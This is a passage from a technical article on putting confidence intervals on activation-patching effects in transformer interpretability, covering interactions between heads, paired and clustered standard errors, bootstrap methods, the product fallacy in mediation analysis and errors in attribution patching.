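Using the closest possible prompts changes what the run measures. When the prompts differ only by swapping the two names, both contain a repeated name, and all four heads of L5H5's type fall outside the top 26 in the noising ranking. The three-name prompt reveals these heads because their contribution is almost entirely interaction.

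Artificial test networks can hide the difference between the two effects. Tracr compiles a short program into a transformer so that researchers can check their methods against a known mechanism. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found an interaction of practically zero for every component and input pair they tested. A method that performs well on those networks may have been tested only where the two effects are practically equal.

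### Patching several heads at once

Adding up single-head effects does not give the effect of a group of heads, because the heads interact. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives an example from the same task, using ablation, which disables a head. The separate effects of ablating 11 copying and backup heads add up to 0.67, but ablating all 11 together lowers the score by 1.30, from an intact value of 2.57. Ablating only the three main copying heads lowers it by 0.28. For a random set of 11 heads, the sum and the joint effect were about equal.

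The effect of patching one group of heads can also depend on whether another group is patched. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured a fall of 3.68 in the logit difference when they patched all 144 heads, which is smaller than the fall of 4.75 from patching only the 26 heads in the known circuit. Patching the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already patched. Anyone reporting an interval for the effect of the other heads therefore needs to state whether the circuit was patched.

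### Testing whether one head's effect depends on another

INT measures the interaction between one head and everything else that the prompt changes. Someone describing a mechanism may have a narrower question, such as whether patching a head would still lower the logit difference by 0.5 after a particular earlier head had changed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan) shows why patching one head at a time generally cannot answer this.

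Let p and q be numbers that summarise the outputs of the earlier and the later head. Patching the earlier head changes p and lets the network recompute q, say to mp + k. Patching the later head changes q and leaves p at its clean value, p₀. The experiment therefore reaches only the points on two lines, q = mp + k and p = p₀. Now take any theory of how the output depends on p and q, and add a multiple of

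(p − p₀)(q − mp − k)

One of the two factors is zero on each line, so the new theory makes the same prediction as the old one for every single-head patch. Their predictions differ only when both heads change. If a theory can be any cubic polynomial, it has 10 coefficients for two heads. Single-head patching can fix only 7 independent combinations of them, which leaves 30% of the degrees of freedom undetermined. With five heads, 71.4% are undetermined.

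These figures apply to connections that are exactly straight lines. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, Kadu and colleagues found that patching one site at a time could in principle detect every cubic term, because real connections are not exactly straight. But the evidence was often weak. In 171 of the runs, the mean square of the term above was more than ten times larger at the points that joint patching reached.

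Their remedy is to measure the dependence directly. Let u and v be replacement outputs for the earlier and the later head, and let 0 stand for the clean output:

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

An ordinary patch of the later head gives the last two terms. The first two need extra runs, in which the researcher changes the earlier head and sets the later head's output to either its replacement value or its clean value. If T is zero, the later head's effect is the same whether or not the earlier head has changed.

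Kadu and colleagues ran this test in GPT-2 small on four heads of L8H6's type and the three main copying heads, including L9H9. For each of 31 combinations of head pair and prompt, they tried 256 pairs of replacement outputs. Across combinations, the typical size of T (its root mean square) had a median of 0.007 logits and, as a share of the copying head's typical effect, a median of 2.62%. The largest individual value in each combination had a median of 17.4% of that typical effect.

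A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both criteria for a small T in all eight sentence templates. One criterion was fairly loose because it compared T with the full range of the copying head's effect, and that range had been about 6.5 times the typical effect in the first study. A planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of their values were too close to rounding error, so Kadu and colleagues treat the result as exploratory.

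An interaction of 2.62% is consistent with the value of −2.281 for L9H9, which is 89% of that head's denoising effect, because T changes one earlier head, whereas INT changes the whole prompt around L9H9 and so has a much larger δ_B. Forcing the copying head's output also excludes the main way in which the earlier heads are thought to influence it, which is by changing the name it attends to. A small T supports reusing the copying head's noising effect after one of these earlier heads changes, provided the copying head's output is held fixed, but it gives no reason to expect the same effect from denoising.

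## Putting an interval on an average patching effect

Once a researcher has chosen between noising and denoising, each prompt pair gives one number, the patching effect on that pair. The average patching effect is the mean of these numbers, and its standard error is the textbook one for a mean:

SE = SD / √n

Here SD is the standard deviation of the effect across the n pairs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues apply this formula to their 1,000 prompt pairs. The noising effect of L9H9, one of the heads that copy the correct name, has a mean of 0.294 and a standard deviation of about 0.60, inferred from the published interval. The standard error is therefore 0.60/√1,000 = 0.019, and the margin is 1.96 × 0.019 = 0.037.

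This calculation does not use the Sobel formula, because patching estimates neither path. The resulting interval also lacks the Sobel interval's excess width near zero. If a head's effects varied between prompts but averaged exactly zero, a 95% interval from a large sample would exclude zero about 5% of the time, as it should.

The interval for an average effect can be narrow even when the effect varies widely between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the known circuit, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the denoising effect was larger than the absolute value of its mean. One copying head, L10H0, has an average denoising effect of 0.821 ± 0.065 but a standard deviation of about 1.05. If its effects were normally distributed, they would be negative on about a fifth of prompts.

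The average effect over the 1,000 pairs has no sampling error as a description of those pairs, so the standard error measures the uncertainty in generalizing to prompts the researcher has not run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats language-model benchmarks the same way, assuming the questions were drawn at random from an unseen "super-population".

Sometimes there is no wider set of prompts to generalise to. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) use prompts that contain 200 copies of two symbols in varying proportions. Three of their four ordering rules allow only one sequence for each proportion. They ran these sequences repeatedly but report no interval for them, because repeats of one prompt pair provide no information about other prompts.

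### The procedure

1. Define the population of prompt pairs, including how the corrupted prompts are made and which pairs the study excludes.
2. Draw n pairs and compute one patching effect for each. If the corruption is random noise, average several draws for each pair first.
3. Plot the n effects and look for skew and outliers.
4. If the effects are roughly symmetric, or n is in the thousands, take the mean plus or minus t standard errors, where t is 1.98 for 100 pairs and 1.96 for large samples. Otherwise use a bootstrap interval that allows for skew.
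5. If prompts share templates and the claim extends to new templates, treat each template as one unit in step 4.

Excluding pairs changes the population that the interval describes, which is easy to overlook. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which patches models that answer questions about the positions of objects in images, keeps a pair only if the model answers both versions correctly. This rule makes sense for studying how a model succeeds, but the interval then applies only to pairs that the model gets right. A weaker model's interval would describe a different population, even with the same images.

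### Keeping the two runs paired

Each patching effect is a difference between two runs on the same prompt. An analyst who saves only the average logit difference of each run, with its standard error, loses that link. Suppose the logit difference has a standard deviation of 2 in both the clean and the patched runs, and the two runs have a correlation of 0.95 across 100 prompts. Each average has a standard error of 0.2. Treating the runs as independent samples gives

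√(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.283

The correct formula, which Miller gives for comparing two models on the same questions, subtracts the variation that the runs share:

√(0.2² + 0.2² − 2 × 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.063

The analyst gets the same standard error by computing the 100 differences and dividing their standard deviation, 0.63, by √100. If the average effect is 0.30, the unpaired interval runs from −0.25 to 0.85 and the paired interval from 0.18 to 0.42. An unpaired analysis would need 20 times as many prompts to produce an interval as narrow as the paired one.

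The mistake can also hide a difference between noising and denoising. The head L11H10 pushes the model towards the wrong name. Vaidvanathan and colleagues report a denoising effect of −0.849 ± 0.040 and a noising effect of −0.828 ± 0.039 for it. The two intervals mostly overlap, and combining them as if they were independent would give an interaction of 0.021 ± 0.056. They compute the interaction pair by pair instead and get 0.021 ± 0.006, which excludes zero. For the copying head L9H6, pairing makes no visible difference (the margin is 0.065 either way), because its two effects are almost uncorrelated across prompts.

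### Prompts that share a template

The formula SD/√n assumes that the pairs are independent. Suppose a researcher writes 20 sentence templates and fills each with 50 sets of names. If the patching effects of two prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the average is larger than the formula implies by a factor of

1 + (50 − 1) × 0.2 = 10.8

The usual standard error is then too small by a factor of √10.8, or about 3.3. The 1,000 prompts give an estimate about as precise as 93 independent prompts would.

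An analyst can correct for the correlation without knowing it. Miller multiplies the deviations from the overall mean for each pair of prompts in the same group, then adds the products to the variance. On three real benchmarks, this made the standard error 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times as large. The largest increase was for DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage. When templates are equal in size, a shortcut is to average the 50 effects within each template and compute an ordinary t interval from the 20 averages. The multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.09 because there are only 20 averages.

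The bootstrap version draws 20 templates with replacement and keeps all the prompts in each. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples questions and their paraphrases the same way. It also cites Messing (2026), who found that standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, so the correct ones would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

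More prompts from the same templates barely help. The standard errors below follow from the formula above, again with a within-template correlation of 0.2.

| Templates | Prompts per template | Standard error, as a fraction of the SD |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.118 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.104 |
| 20 | Unlimited | 0.100 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.053 |

The second and fourth rows both use 1,000 prompts, but spreading them over 100 templates halves the standard error.

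With few templates, even the corrected interval can be wrong. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) warns that the t interval can be unreliable when there are few groups or the groups differ greatly, and discusses alternatives based on the jackknife and a "wild cluster" bootstrap. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova simulated small benchmarks with grouped questions. Normal-theory intervals missed their nominal coverage with or without the correction.

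Whether the interval should account for templates depends on the claim. If a generator picks a template at random for each prompt, the prompts are independent draws from that generator, and SD/√n is the correct standard error for generalizing to further prompts from it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use a formula that makes no adjustment for templates, so their interval of 0.26 to 0.33 for noising L9H9 is defensible as a claim about the generator, but harder to defend as one about indirect-object sentences in general. If the 1,000 pairs were spread evenly over the generator's 15 templates and had a within-template correlation of 0.2 (an assumed figure), the interval for new templates would be about 0.14 to 0.45.

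### Random corruption

When the corruption is random noise, the effect on a single prompt varies from draw to draw. With K draws per prompt, the variance of the average is

(variance between prompts + variance between draws / K) / n

Miller derives this formula for models that answer the same question several times, and the same algebra applies here. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.6 between prompts and 0.8 between draws on one prompt. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.100 with one draw per prompt, 0.072 with four and 0.064 with 12. Reducing it below 0.060 would require more prompts.

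An analyst who pools the 1,200 results from 12 draws per prompt as if they were independent would report a standard error of 0.029, less than half the correct value. That figure would be correct for 1,200 different prompts with one draw each, so a researcher who can generate more prompts should use computing time on new prompts. Averaging many draws per prompt is worthwhile when prompts are scarce or when the effect on each prompt is of interest.

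When Li and colleagues use random replacement activations, they average 12 draws for each prompt before calculating their scores. They report the variation between draws separately from the uncertainty due to prompts.

### Skewed effects

A head that matters on only a few prompts produces many effects near zero and a few large ones. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) tests several intervals on data of this general shape, drawn from an exponential distribution (skewness 2). An accurate 95% interval lies entirely below the true mean in 2.5% of samples and entirely above it in another 2.5%. The table shows how large a sample each method needs before both rates are between 2.25% and 2.75%.

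| Interval for a mean | Sample size needed |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap t | 101 |
| Skewness-adjusted t | 220 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 2,383 |
| Ordinary t | 4,815 |

This standard is strict, because total coverage is close to 95% even with 100 observations. At that sample size, the large-sample approximation in the same work implies that the ordinary t interval lies entirely below the true mean in about 4.2% of samples and entirely above it in about 0.8%. The sample size needed to meet the standard is also proportional to the square of the skewness, so it falls to about 300 for a skewness of 0.5.

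The imbalance resembles the one in the Sobel interval. A sample that contains few of the large effects has both a low mean and a small standard deviation, so its interval is short and centered too low.

The bootstrap t interval corrects for this by estimating how the mean and its standard error vary together. For each resample, the analyst subtracts the original mean from the resample's mean and divides by the resample's own standard error. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these ratios replace −1.96 and 1.96, and the upper percentile sets the lower limit. A similar method performed poorly for products of coefficients, where the analyst had to divide by the Sobel standard error, but for a mean the analyst can divide by SD/√n.

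The skewness-adjusted interval needs no resampling:

mean + SE × [k(1 + 2t²) ± t], where k = skewness / (6√n)

For 100 patching effects with a mean of 0.30, a standard deviation of 0.60 and a skewness of 2, adjusting the interval for skewness moves it from 0.18–0.42 to 0.20–0.44. The adjustment uses the sample skewness, which tends to be too low in small samples.

Some studies record only whether the patch changes the model's answer. Each pair then scores 0 or 1, and the t interval can fail badly. If none of 20 answers changes, the standard deviation is zero and the interval has no width. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives 0% to 16%. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 questions, nominal 95% normal-theory intervals for such scores covered the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. Miller accepts normal-theory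 intervals more readily and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple mean over many questions. The disagreement is mostly about small samples. The 92.5% figure does not apply to intervals for logit differences, whose coverage depends on how skewed those differences are.

### What patching studies report

Méloux and colleagues write that researchers rarely report circuits with uncertainty estimates. They recommend rerunning the whole circuit search on at least 100 bootstrap resamples. A hundred resamples are enough to see whether the circuit is stable, but too few to estimate the limits of a 95% interval reliably, because only two or three would fall beyond each limit.

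Recent studies that do give intervals for patching use several methods:

| Study | What the interval treats as one observation | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Vaidvanathan and colleagues | A prompt pair (1,000 pairs) | Mean ± 1.96 standard errors |
| *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* | A prompt pair (usually 100 pairs) | Percentile bootstrap, 2,000 resamples |
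| Li and colleagues | A unique matched pair, with all its runs | Percentile cluster bootstrap, 1,000 resamples |

*Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) also reports bootstrap intervals for activation patching, in three models. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* instead presents its counts as consistency checks and makes no claim about a wider population, because its 185 runs share models, tasks and often prompts, and cover only 38 distinct combinations of the three.

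Li and colleagues describe their resampling in the most detail. They study how a model's preference between two answer words changes with the proportion of two symbols in the prompt. In the patching runs, they replace the outputs of selected heads with average outputs from prompts with the other proportion. Each bootstrap resample draws whole matched pairs of prompts, one with many copies of a symbol and one with few, and uses the same pairs for the clean, ablated and patched runs. In a related experiment with ordinary sentences, they ask each question in two opposite forms and keep both forms together when resampling.

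Under the one ordering rule that allows many sequences, two ways of choosing eight heads differ by 0.039 on a score that combines ablation and patching, with an interval of 0.015 to 0.065. Under the other three rules, the differences are 0.006, 0.030 and 0.031, without intervals. Each of these three comes from a single input, so the data don't show how much it would vary and don't justify a similar margin.

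The interval of 0.015 to 0.065 accounts for fewer sources of uncertainty than the term "cluster bootstrap" may suggest. Each cluster is one matched pair, and the wording around the symbols is fixed, so the interval does not account for changes in that wording. Li and colleagues tested two other wordings separately and report the observed range of scores. The interval also excludes uncertainty from choosing the heads and the replacement activations, because the bootstrap holds both fixed.

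### Checking coverage on a pool of prompts

A researcher can measure the coverage of any of these intervals directly, using real patching effects:

1. Generate a large pool of prompt pairs, such as 10,000, and save the patching effect on each. Treat the pool as the population, so that its mean is the true value.
2. Draw n effects from the pool at random, with replacement, and compute the interval.
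3. Record whether the interval contains the pool mean, lies entirely below it or lies entirely above it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times and report the three percentages.

Only the first step runs the network. For one head, that step takes 30,000 passes, three for each pair. With 10,000 repetitions, the random error in the estimated coverage is about 0.2 percentage points.

Drawing samples without replacement can overstate an interval's coverage. A sample of 500 from a pool of 1,000 contains half the pool, so its mean varies less than SD/√n implies, and an accurate 95% interval would appear to cover the pool mean 99.4% of the time. To check an interval meant for new templates, the researcher has to draw whole templates from a pool that contains many more than each sample uses. The 15 templates of Wang and colleagues are too few for this.

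To see why the two kinds of miss need separate counts, suppose a head contributes 3 logits on 10% of prompts and nothing on the rest, so its average effect is 0.30 logits. The binomial distribution then gives the coverage of the ordinary t interval without simulation.

| Prompts in the sample | Coverage | Interval entirely below 0.30 | Interval entirely above 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 87.9% | 11.2% | 0.9% |
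| 200 | 92.7% | 5.7% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 95.3% | 3.0% | 1.7% |

In a sample of 50 prompts, the head should be active on about five. In 11.2% of samples it is active on two or fewer, and the interval's upper limit is then below 0.30. With 1,000 prompts the total coverage is slightly above 95%, but the interval is still nearly twice as likely to lie entirely below the true average effect as entirely above it.

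No published study appears to have made this check for activation patching. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) applies the same design to a model's average error on a fixed pool of test data. It draws 1,000 samples and counts how often a nominal 90% interval contains the value for the whole pool. On the four datasets it shows, its own intervals reach the intended coverage.

The closest thing to such an interval in the patching literature is a comparison of sample sizes in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*. Its experiments first used 50 pairs per condition and later 100. Of 119 tests for a difference between the two sets of results, five had p-values below 0.05, close to the six expected by chance. Effects were measured as differences in probability, and the largest change in an effect was 0.234, although the median change was only 0.010.

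The 95% intervals for the two sample sizes overlapped in 129 of 132 conditions, but this does not show that their coverage is 95%. Accurate intervals from independent samples of 50 and 100 would fail to overlap only about 0.6% of the time, so fewer than one failure would be expected in 132 conditions. Failures should be even rarer where the larger sample included the original 50 pairs. Still, three failures are too few to show that the intervals are too narrow, particularly as the conditions share models and images.

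## Multiplying coefficients estimated from a network's activations

Patching measures an indirect effect without estimating an a-path or a b-path. A researcher can still compute a product of two estimates, for instance by regressing activations on prompts, or by multiplying a head's average shift by its average influence on the output. The Sobel formula gives an interval for any such product, but the interval may not cover the effect that patching would measure.

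No published study appears to have used a Sobel or delta-method interval for effects inside a language model. Researchers have usually intervened on the model directly. For example, *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) sets one neuron to the value it would have had on an altered prompt and records the relative change in the output. One of the nearest uses of the delta method is in *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026), which combines metrics of a whole AI system, not of its activations, into one score, such as their geometric mean. It estimates the covariances between the metrics with a paired bootstrap and compares the widths of the intervals with and without those covariances.

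### A head's output has no single a or b

Body fat is one number, but the output of an attention head in GPT-2 small is a list of 64 numbers. Changing the prompt can shift all 64, and the logit difference has a separate sensitivity to each. If the later layers respond linearly, the indirect effect is the sum of 64 products, each a shift times its sensitivity.

Suppose a head's output had only two numbers, with shifts of 3 and 1 and sensitivities of 0.2 and −0.4. The indirect effect would be 3 × 0.2 + 1 × (−0.4) = 0.2. Using only the first number would give 0.6, and using only the second would give −0.4, which has the wrong sign.

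Any analysis with a single a and b must therefore measure the activation along one chosen direction. In the 185 runs of *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu and colleagues used the direction that separates the model's two candidate answers. For many connections, patching the earlier site barely moved the later one along that direction. The earlier site may still have an influence. A head such as L8H6, which steers later heads away from a name, could matter a great deal while shifting very little along the answer direction.

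In the two-number example, projecting the shift onto the sensitivities would give the right answer, 0.2. In a real network the sensitivities change from prompt to prompt, so no fixed direction works for every prompt.

### Regressing the output on an activation

Suppose the researcher chooses one coordinate, M, and records it together with the logit difference Y on many clean prompts (X = 1) and corrupted prompts (X = 0). Regressing M on X gives a sound estimate of the a-path, because the researcher decides which prompts are corrupted. The estimate of the b-path comes from regressing Y on M and X, and it can be badly wrong.

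With X held fixed, M varies only because the prompts contain different names, places and sentence structures. Those differences also change the activations of other heads, which also affect the output and so confound the b-path, much as diet confounds the relationship between body fat and blood pressure.

In an invented case, the logit difference, Y, depends only on another head's activation, W, and not on M. Among prompts of the same type, M and W each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. The regression slope of Y on M is then 0.5 instead of 0. If the a-path is 1, then 400 prompts, half of each type, typically give an estimated indirect effect of about 0.5 with a Sobel standard error of 0.066, so the interval runs from 0.37 to 0.63. With 40,000 prompts, it would run from 0.487 to 0.513. Patching M would not change the logit difference on any prompt.

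As in the exercise study, randomly assigning X does not prevent this. In an example from the research methods blog Data Colada, a teacher randomly assigns quizzes to make students study more. Students who love maths study more whether or not they are given quizzes, so the estimated effect of studying still includes the effect of loving maths.

Adding the other components to the regression does not solve the problem in a network, for two reasons. Adjusting for components in later layers removes whatever part of the head's effect passes through them. Adjusting fully for everything in earlier layers leaves no variation in the head's output, M, from which to estimate the b-path, because M is a fixed function of the head's input. In a study of people, by contrast, two people with the same exercise, age and diet can still differ in body fat, and a regression can use that difference. Any variation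 in M that remains after a linear adjustment comes from nonlinear dependence on the input that the adjustment missed.

The researcher can create the missing variation by overwriting the head's activation while leaving the rest of the prompt's computation alone. The slope is then free of confounding, but Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that a component's effect depends on the state of the other components, so the effect is not one constant b. However, a researcher who can overwrite the activation can also insert its corrupted value and measure the indirect effect directly.

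### Multiplying two averages

For studies of people, Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011) warn in *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality* that randomising both the treatment and the intermediate variable is not enough to identify a causal mechanism. One difficulty is that separate experiments give the average a and the average b, while the average indirect effect depends on which values of a and b occur together in the same person.

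Consider a head for which interventions have given the correct shift and sensitivity on every prompt:

| Prompts | Shift in activation (a) | Change in output per unit of activation (b) | Indirect effect (ab) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Other half | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On half of the prompts the corruption changes the head's activation, but later layers ignore it. On the other half later layers would respond, but the activation stays the same. The head transmits nothing on any prompt, yet the product of the averages is 1. The general rule is

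average of ab = (average a)(average b) + cov(a, b)

where cov(a, b) is the covariance of the two quantities across prompts. It is −1 here, which cancels the product exactly. Glynn (2012), in *The Product and Difference Fallacies for Indirect Effects*, calls the omission of this term the product fallacy and shows that it can reverse the sign of an effect, or hide one, even when both regressions are unbiased.

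Suppose the researcher draws 400 prompts at random and applies the Sobel formula to the averages of a and b. Each coefficient has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, so each average has a standard error of 1/√400 = 0.05. If the sample contains equal numbers of both types, the estimate is 1, its Sobel standard error is √(1² × 0.05² + 1² × 0.05²) = 0.071, and the 95% interval is 0.86 to 1.14. The true average effect is zero, about 14 standard errors below the estimate.

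The standard error is also far too large for the product it describes. A sample that happens to contain more prompts of the first type has a higher average a and a lower average b, so the errors in the two averages cancel. The covariance between the estimated averages is −0.0025, and including it in the delta-method formula gives

0.0025 + 0.0025 − 2 × 0.0025 = 0

The first-order variance is zero, so only second-order variation remains. The actual standard deviation of the product is about 0.0035, a twentieth of the Sobel standard error. An interval can be 20 times too wide for the quantity it estimates, the product of the averages, and still exclude the indirect effect, which is the average of the products. If the researcher had measured a and b on separate samples of 400 prompts, the Sobel standard error would be accurate, but the interval would still exclude the indirect effect.

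The opposite error, a missed effect, could easily occur in a network. A head's activation might be positive when the answer is the first name in the sentence and negative when it is the second. Relative to a neutral corrupted prompt, it might shift by +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half. The sensitivity would change sign with the shift, because the logit difference is always the correct name's score minus the other name's. The effect would be 1 on every prompt, but the shift and the sensitivity would each average zero. In a sample where each average was 0.05, the Sobel interval would be −0.004 to 0.009.

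Published averages and standard errors allow only a rough correction. The covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations in absolute value. With averages of 1 and standard deviations of 1, the average indirect effect could be anywhere from 0 to 2. More prompts would make the estimates of the averages and standard deviations more precise but would not narrow that range.

#### What happens in repeated-measures studies

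Psychologists met the same problem when they measured people repeatedly. Bauer, Preacher and Gil (2006), in *Conceptualizing and Testing Random Indirect Effects and Moderated Mediation in Multilevel Models*, used daily diaries from patients with sickle cell disease to ask whether emotional reactions to pain explain its effect on stress. Both a and b can differ between patients. They fit both equations as one model, which also estimates s, the covariance between a and b across patients. The average indirect effect is ab + s, where a and b are the average slopes.

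Their simulations used average paths of 0.3 or 0.6 and covariances of −0.113, 0 or 0.113. When both average paths are 0.6 and the covariance is positive, the average effect is 0.473, but the product of the average paths is 0.36, about a quarter too low. When both are 0.3 and the covariance is negative, the average effect is −0.023, but the product is 0.09.

The variance that they give for the estimate is

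b²·var(a) + a²·var(b) + var(a)·var(b) + 2ab·cov(a, b) + cov(a, b)² + var(s)

where the variances and covariances refer to the estimates. The last term has an unexpected benefit. When both average paths are zero, the Sobel test almost never rejects, because the first-order variation disappears. The estimate of s continues to vary from sample to sample, and its distribution is roughly normal in large samples. In simulations with a, b and s all zero and normally distributed slopes, Bauer and colleagues found that an interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors excluded zero in 4.2% of samples, compared with 0.009% for the Sobel interval in the simple model. Coverage of non-zero effects was about 94% with normally distributed slopes and about 90% with skewed ones.

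In *The Impact of Ignoring Random Slopes*, Bogaert, Loh and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when analysts assume that everyone has the same slopes. Their motivating example is a computer game in which a 250-millisecond delay between the mouse and the cursor lowers players' hit rate, which in turn lowers their ratings of their own performance. They simulated 648 conditions, with 1,000 datasets in each. When slopes differed between people, coverage fell to 0% in multiple conditions. The standard errors were too small, but even with robust standard errors, coverage was at most 85%, because the estimate was also biased whenever the two slopes were correlated. Coverage worsened as the number of people and measurements per person grew.

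The covariance is hard to obtain in studies of people. Glynn notes that regressions on cross-sectional data cannot identify it because they do not give a separate effect for each individual. Splitting the sample into more similar groups can help. In a reanalysis of data on religious tradition, sex ratios and democracy across countries, Glynn separated high-income countries from the rest. The average estimates of the two paths changed little, but the estimated indirect effect changed considerably.

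A researcher studying a network can measure both quantities on each prompt, multiply them, and average the products across prompts. In the table above, this average is zero. This estimate includes the covariance, and the correct confidence interval is the ordinary one for a mean, not the Sobel interval.

### Attribution patching

For each pair of prompts, attribution patching computes the gradient of the output metric with respect to every number in the head's activation, multiplies each gradient by the change in that number between the two prompts, and adds up the products. It uses the whole activation vector and multiplies before averaging across prompts. Because the gradient comes from the network's own equations, the method requires no regression that other heads could confound. Its appeal is speed, since a single backward pass computes the gradients for all the heads.

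Each prompt pair thus gives one number with no sampling error, and the standard error of the average is SD/√n, as for exact patching. But the confidence interval is for the average of the approximation, which can differ from the average effect of exact patching because the gradient describes how the output responds to a very small change in the activation, while a patch makes a large change.

Suppose that moving a head's activation a fraction t of the way to its patched value changes the logit difference by 0.2t + 0.3t², on average. Attribution patching estimates the effect of the full patch as 0.2, the slope at t = 0, but the full patch changes the logit difference by 0.5. If the attribution scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 across prompts, the 95% interval is 0.16 to 0.24 with 1,000 prompts and 0.196 to 0.204 with 100,000. Neither interval contains 0.5, and adding prompts only narrows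 the interval around 0.2.

#### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the patching effect as

gradient · δ + ½ δ·H·δ + remainder

where δ is the change in the component's activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to that activation. The first term is the attribution score. The second is usually the largest part of the error, and it equals 0.3 in the example above. (This is curvature along the component's own patch. The interaction INT, by contrast, depends on curvature between the component and everything else, so a head can have one without the other.)

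Earlier corrections focused on the nonlinearity of the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's own and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Correcting the scores with the component's curvature gave errors above 750%, larger than those of the uncorrected scores.

Their correction computes the second term directly, which takes one extra backward pass per component. When the patch is so large that the approximation is poor even with this term, a multi-step version divides the patch into K smaller steps and corrects each one. In theory, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

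They tested the method on 14 combinations of model and task, using the log-probability of the correct word as the output. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
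| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-2, completing a later year | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

For indirect objects in GPT-2 and Llama, five steps remove more than 80% of the error. In Pythia-410M, a single step overshoots and more than doubles the error. On the factual tasks, the error barely improves. After five steps, it is still between 32% and 64% across the five models tested on them.

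Curvature may not fully explain those errors. Zhang and Wang also tried integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points along the patch. On the three factual tasks where they ran both methods, the errors agreed to within about half a percentage point. Both methods should converge on the exact effect as the steps become finer, so either the output bends very sharply between the sampled points, or the scores differ from the patching effects for some other reason.

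#### Detecting and correcting the bias

Before running any patches, a researcher can divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the attribution score. Zhang and Wang call this ratio the reliability score. A value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In the invented example, the score is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. GPT-2's head L4H11, which detects repeated names, has a score of 1.32. Attribution patching understates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th among the heads, whereas exact patching ranks it 7th. The one-step correction moves it to 12th.

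The score flags most of the bad estimates, but it also flags many acceptable ones. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose relative error exceeded 50%, but only 36% of the components above the threshold had errors that large. These false positives matter little if the next step is only to correct the flagged components. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, correcting the components above a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting all of them, with 28% of the computation.

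The approximation also makes the scores noisier relative to their size. For the connections in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of attribution scores across prompts often exceeded their mean, whereas for exact effects it was about half the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean instead of half the mean, a researcher needs four times as many prompts to get an interval of the same relative width, and that interval is still for the approximate effect rather than the exact one.

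One way to get a valid interval for the average patching effect is to measure the average error on a smaller sample and add it to the average attribution score. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. Suppose attribution scores from 10,000 prompts have a standard deviation of 0.6, and exact patching on another 200 prompts shows errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error of the corrected average is

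√(0.6²/10,000 + 0.3²/200) = 0.022

If the errors are unrelated to the scores, the exact effects have a standard deviation of 0.67, so the 200 exact patches alone would give a standard error of 0.047. These figures are illustrative, not published results. The gain disappears when the errors vary as much as the exact effects do. Guided-AP, which Zhang and Wang describe as complementary to their method, uses a few exact measurements to learn systematic errors and correct individual scores, both within and across prompts.

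### A steering experiment analysed by regression

At least one recent experiment on a model's internal states uses a product of path coefficients, although its mediators are not activations. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model declines to answer a question because its confidence is low. They gave Gemma 3 27B a set of 500 factual questions, each with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain.

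They changed the model's confidence by activation steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the activations as the model runs. The vector was the average activation on 25 questions where the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, minus the average on 25 questions where its preference was weak. They added the vector to raise confidence and its negative to lower it, at four strengths each. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest low-confidence steering and 7.0% under the strongest high-confidence steering.

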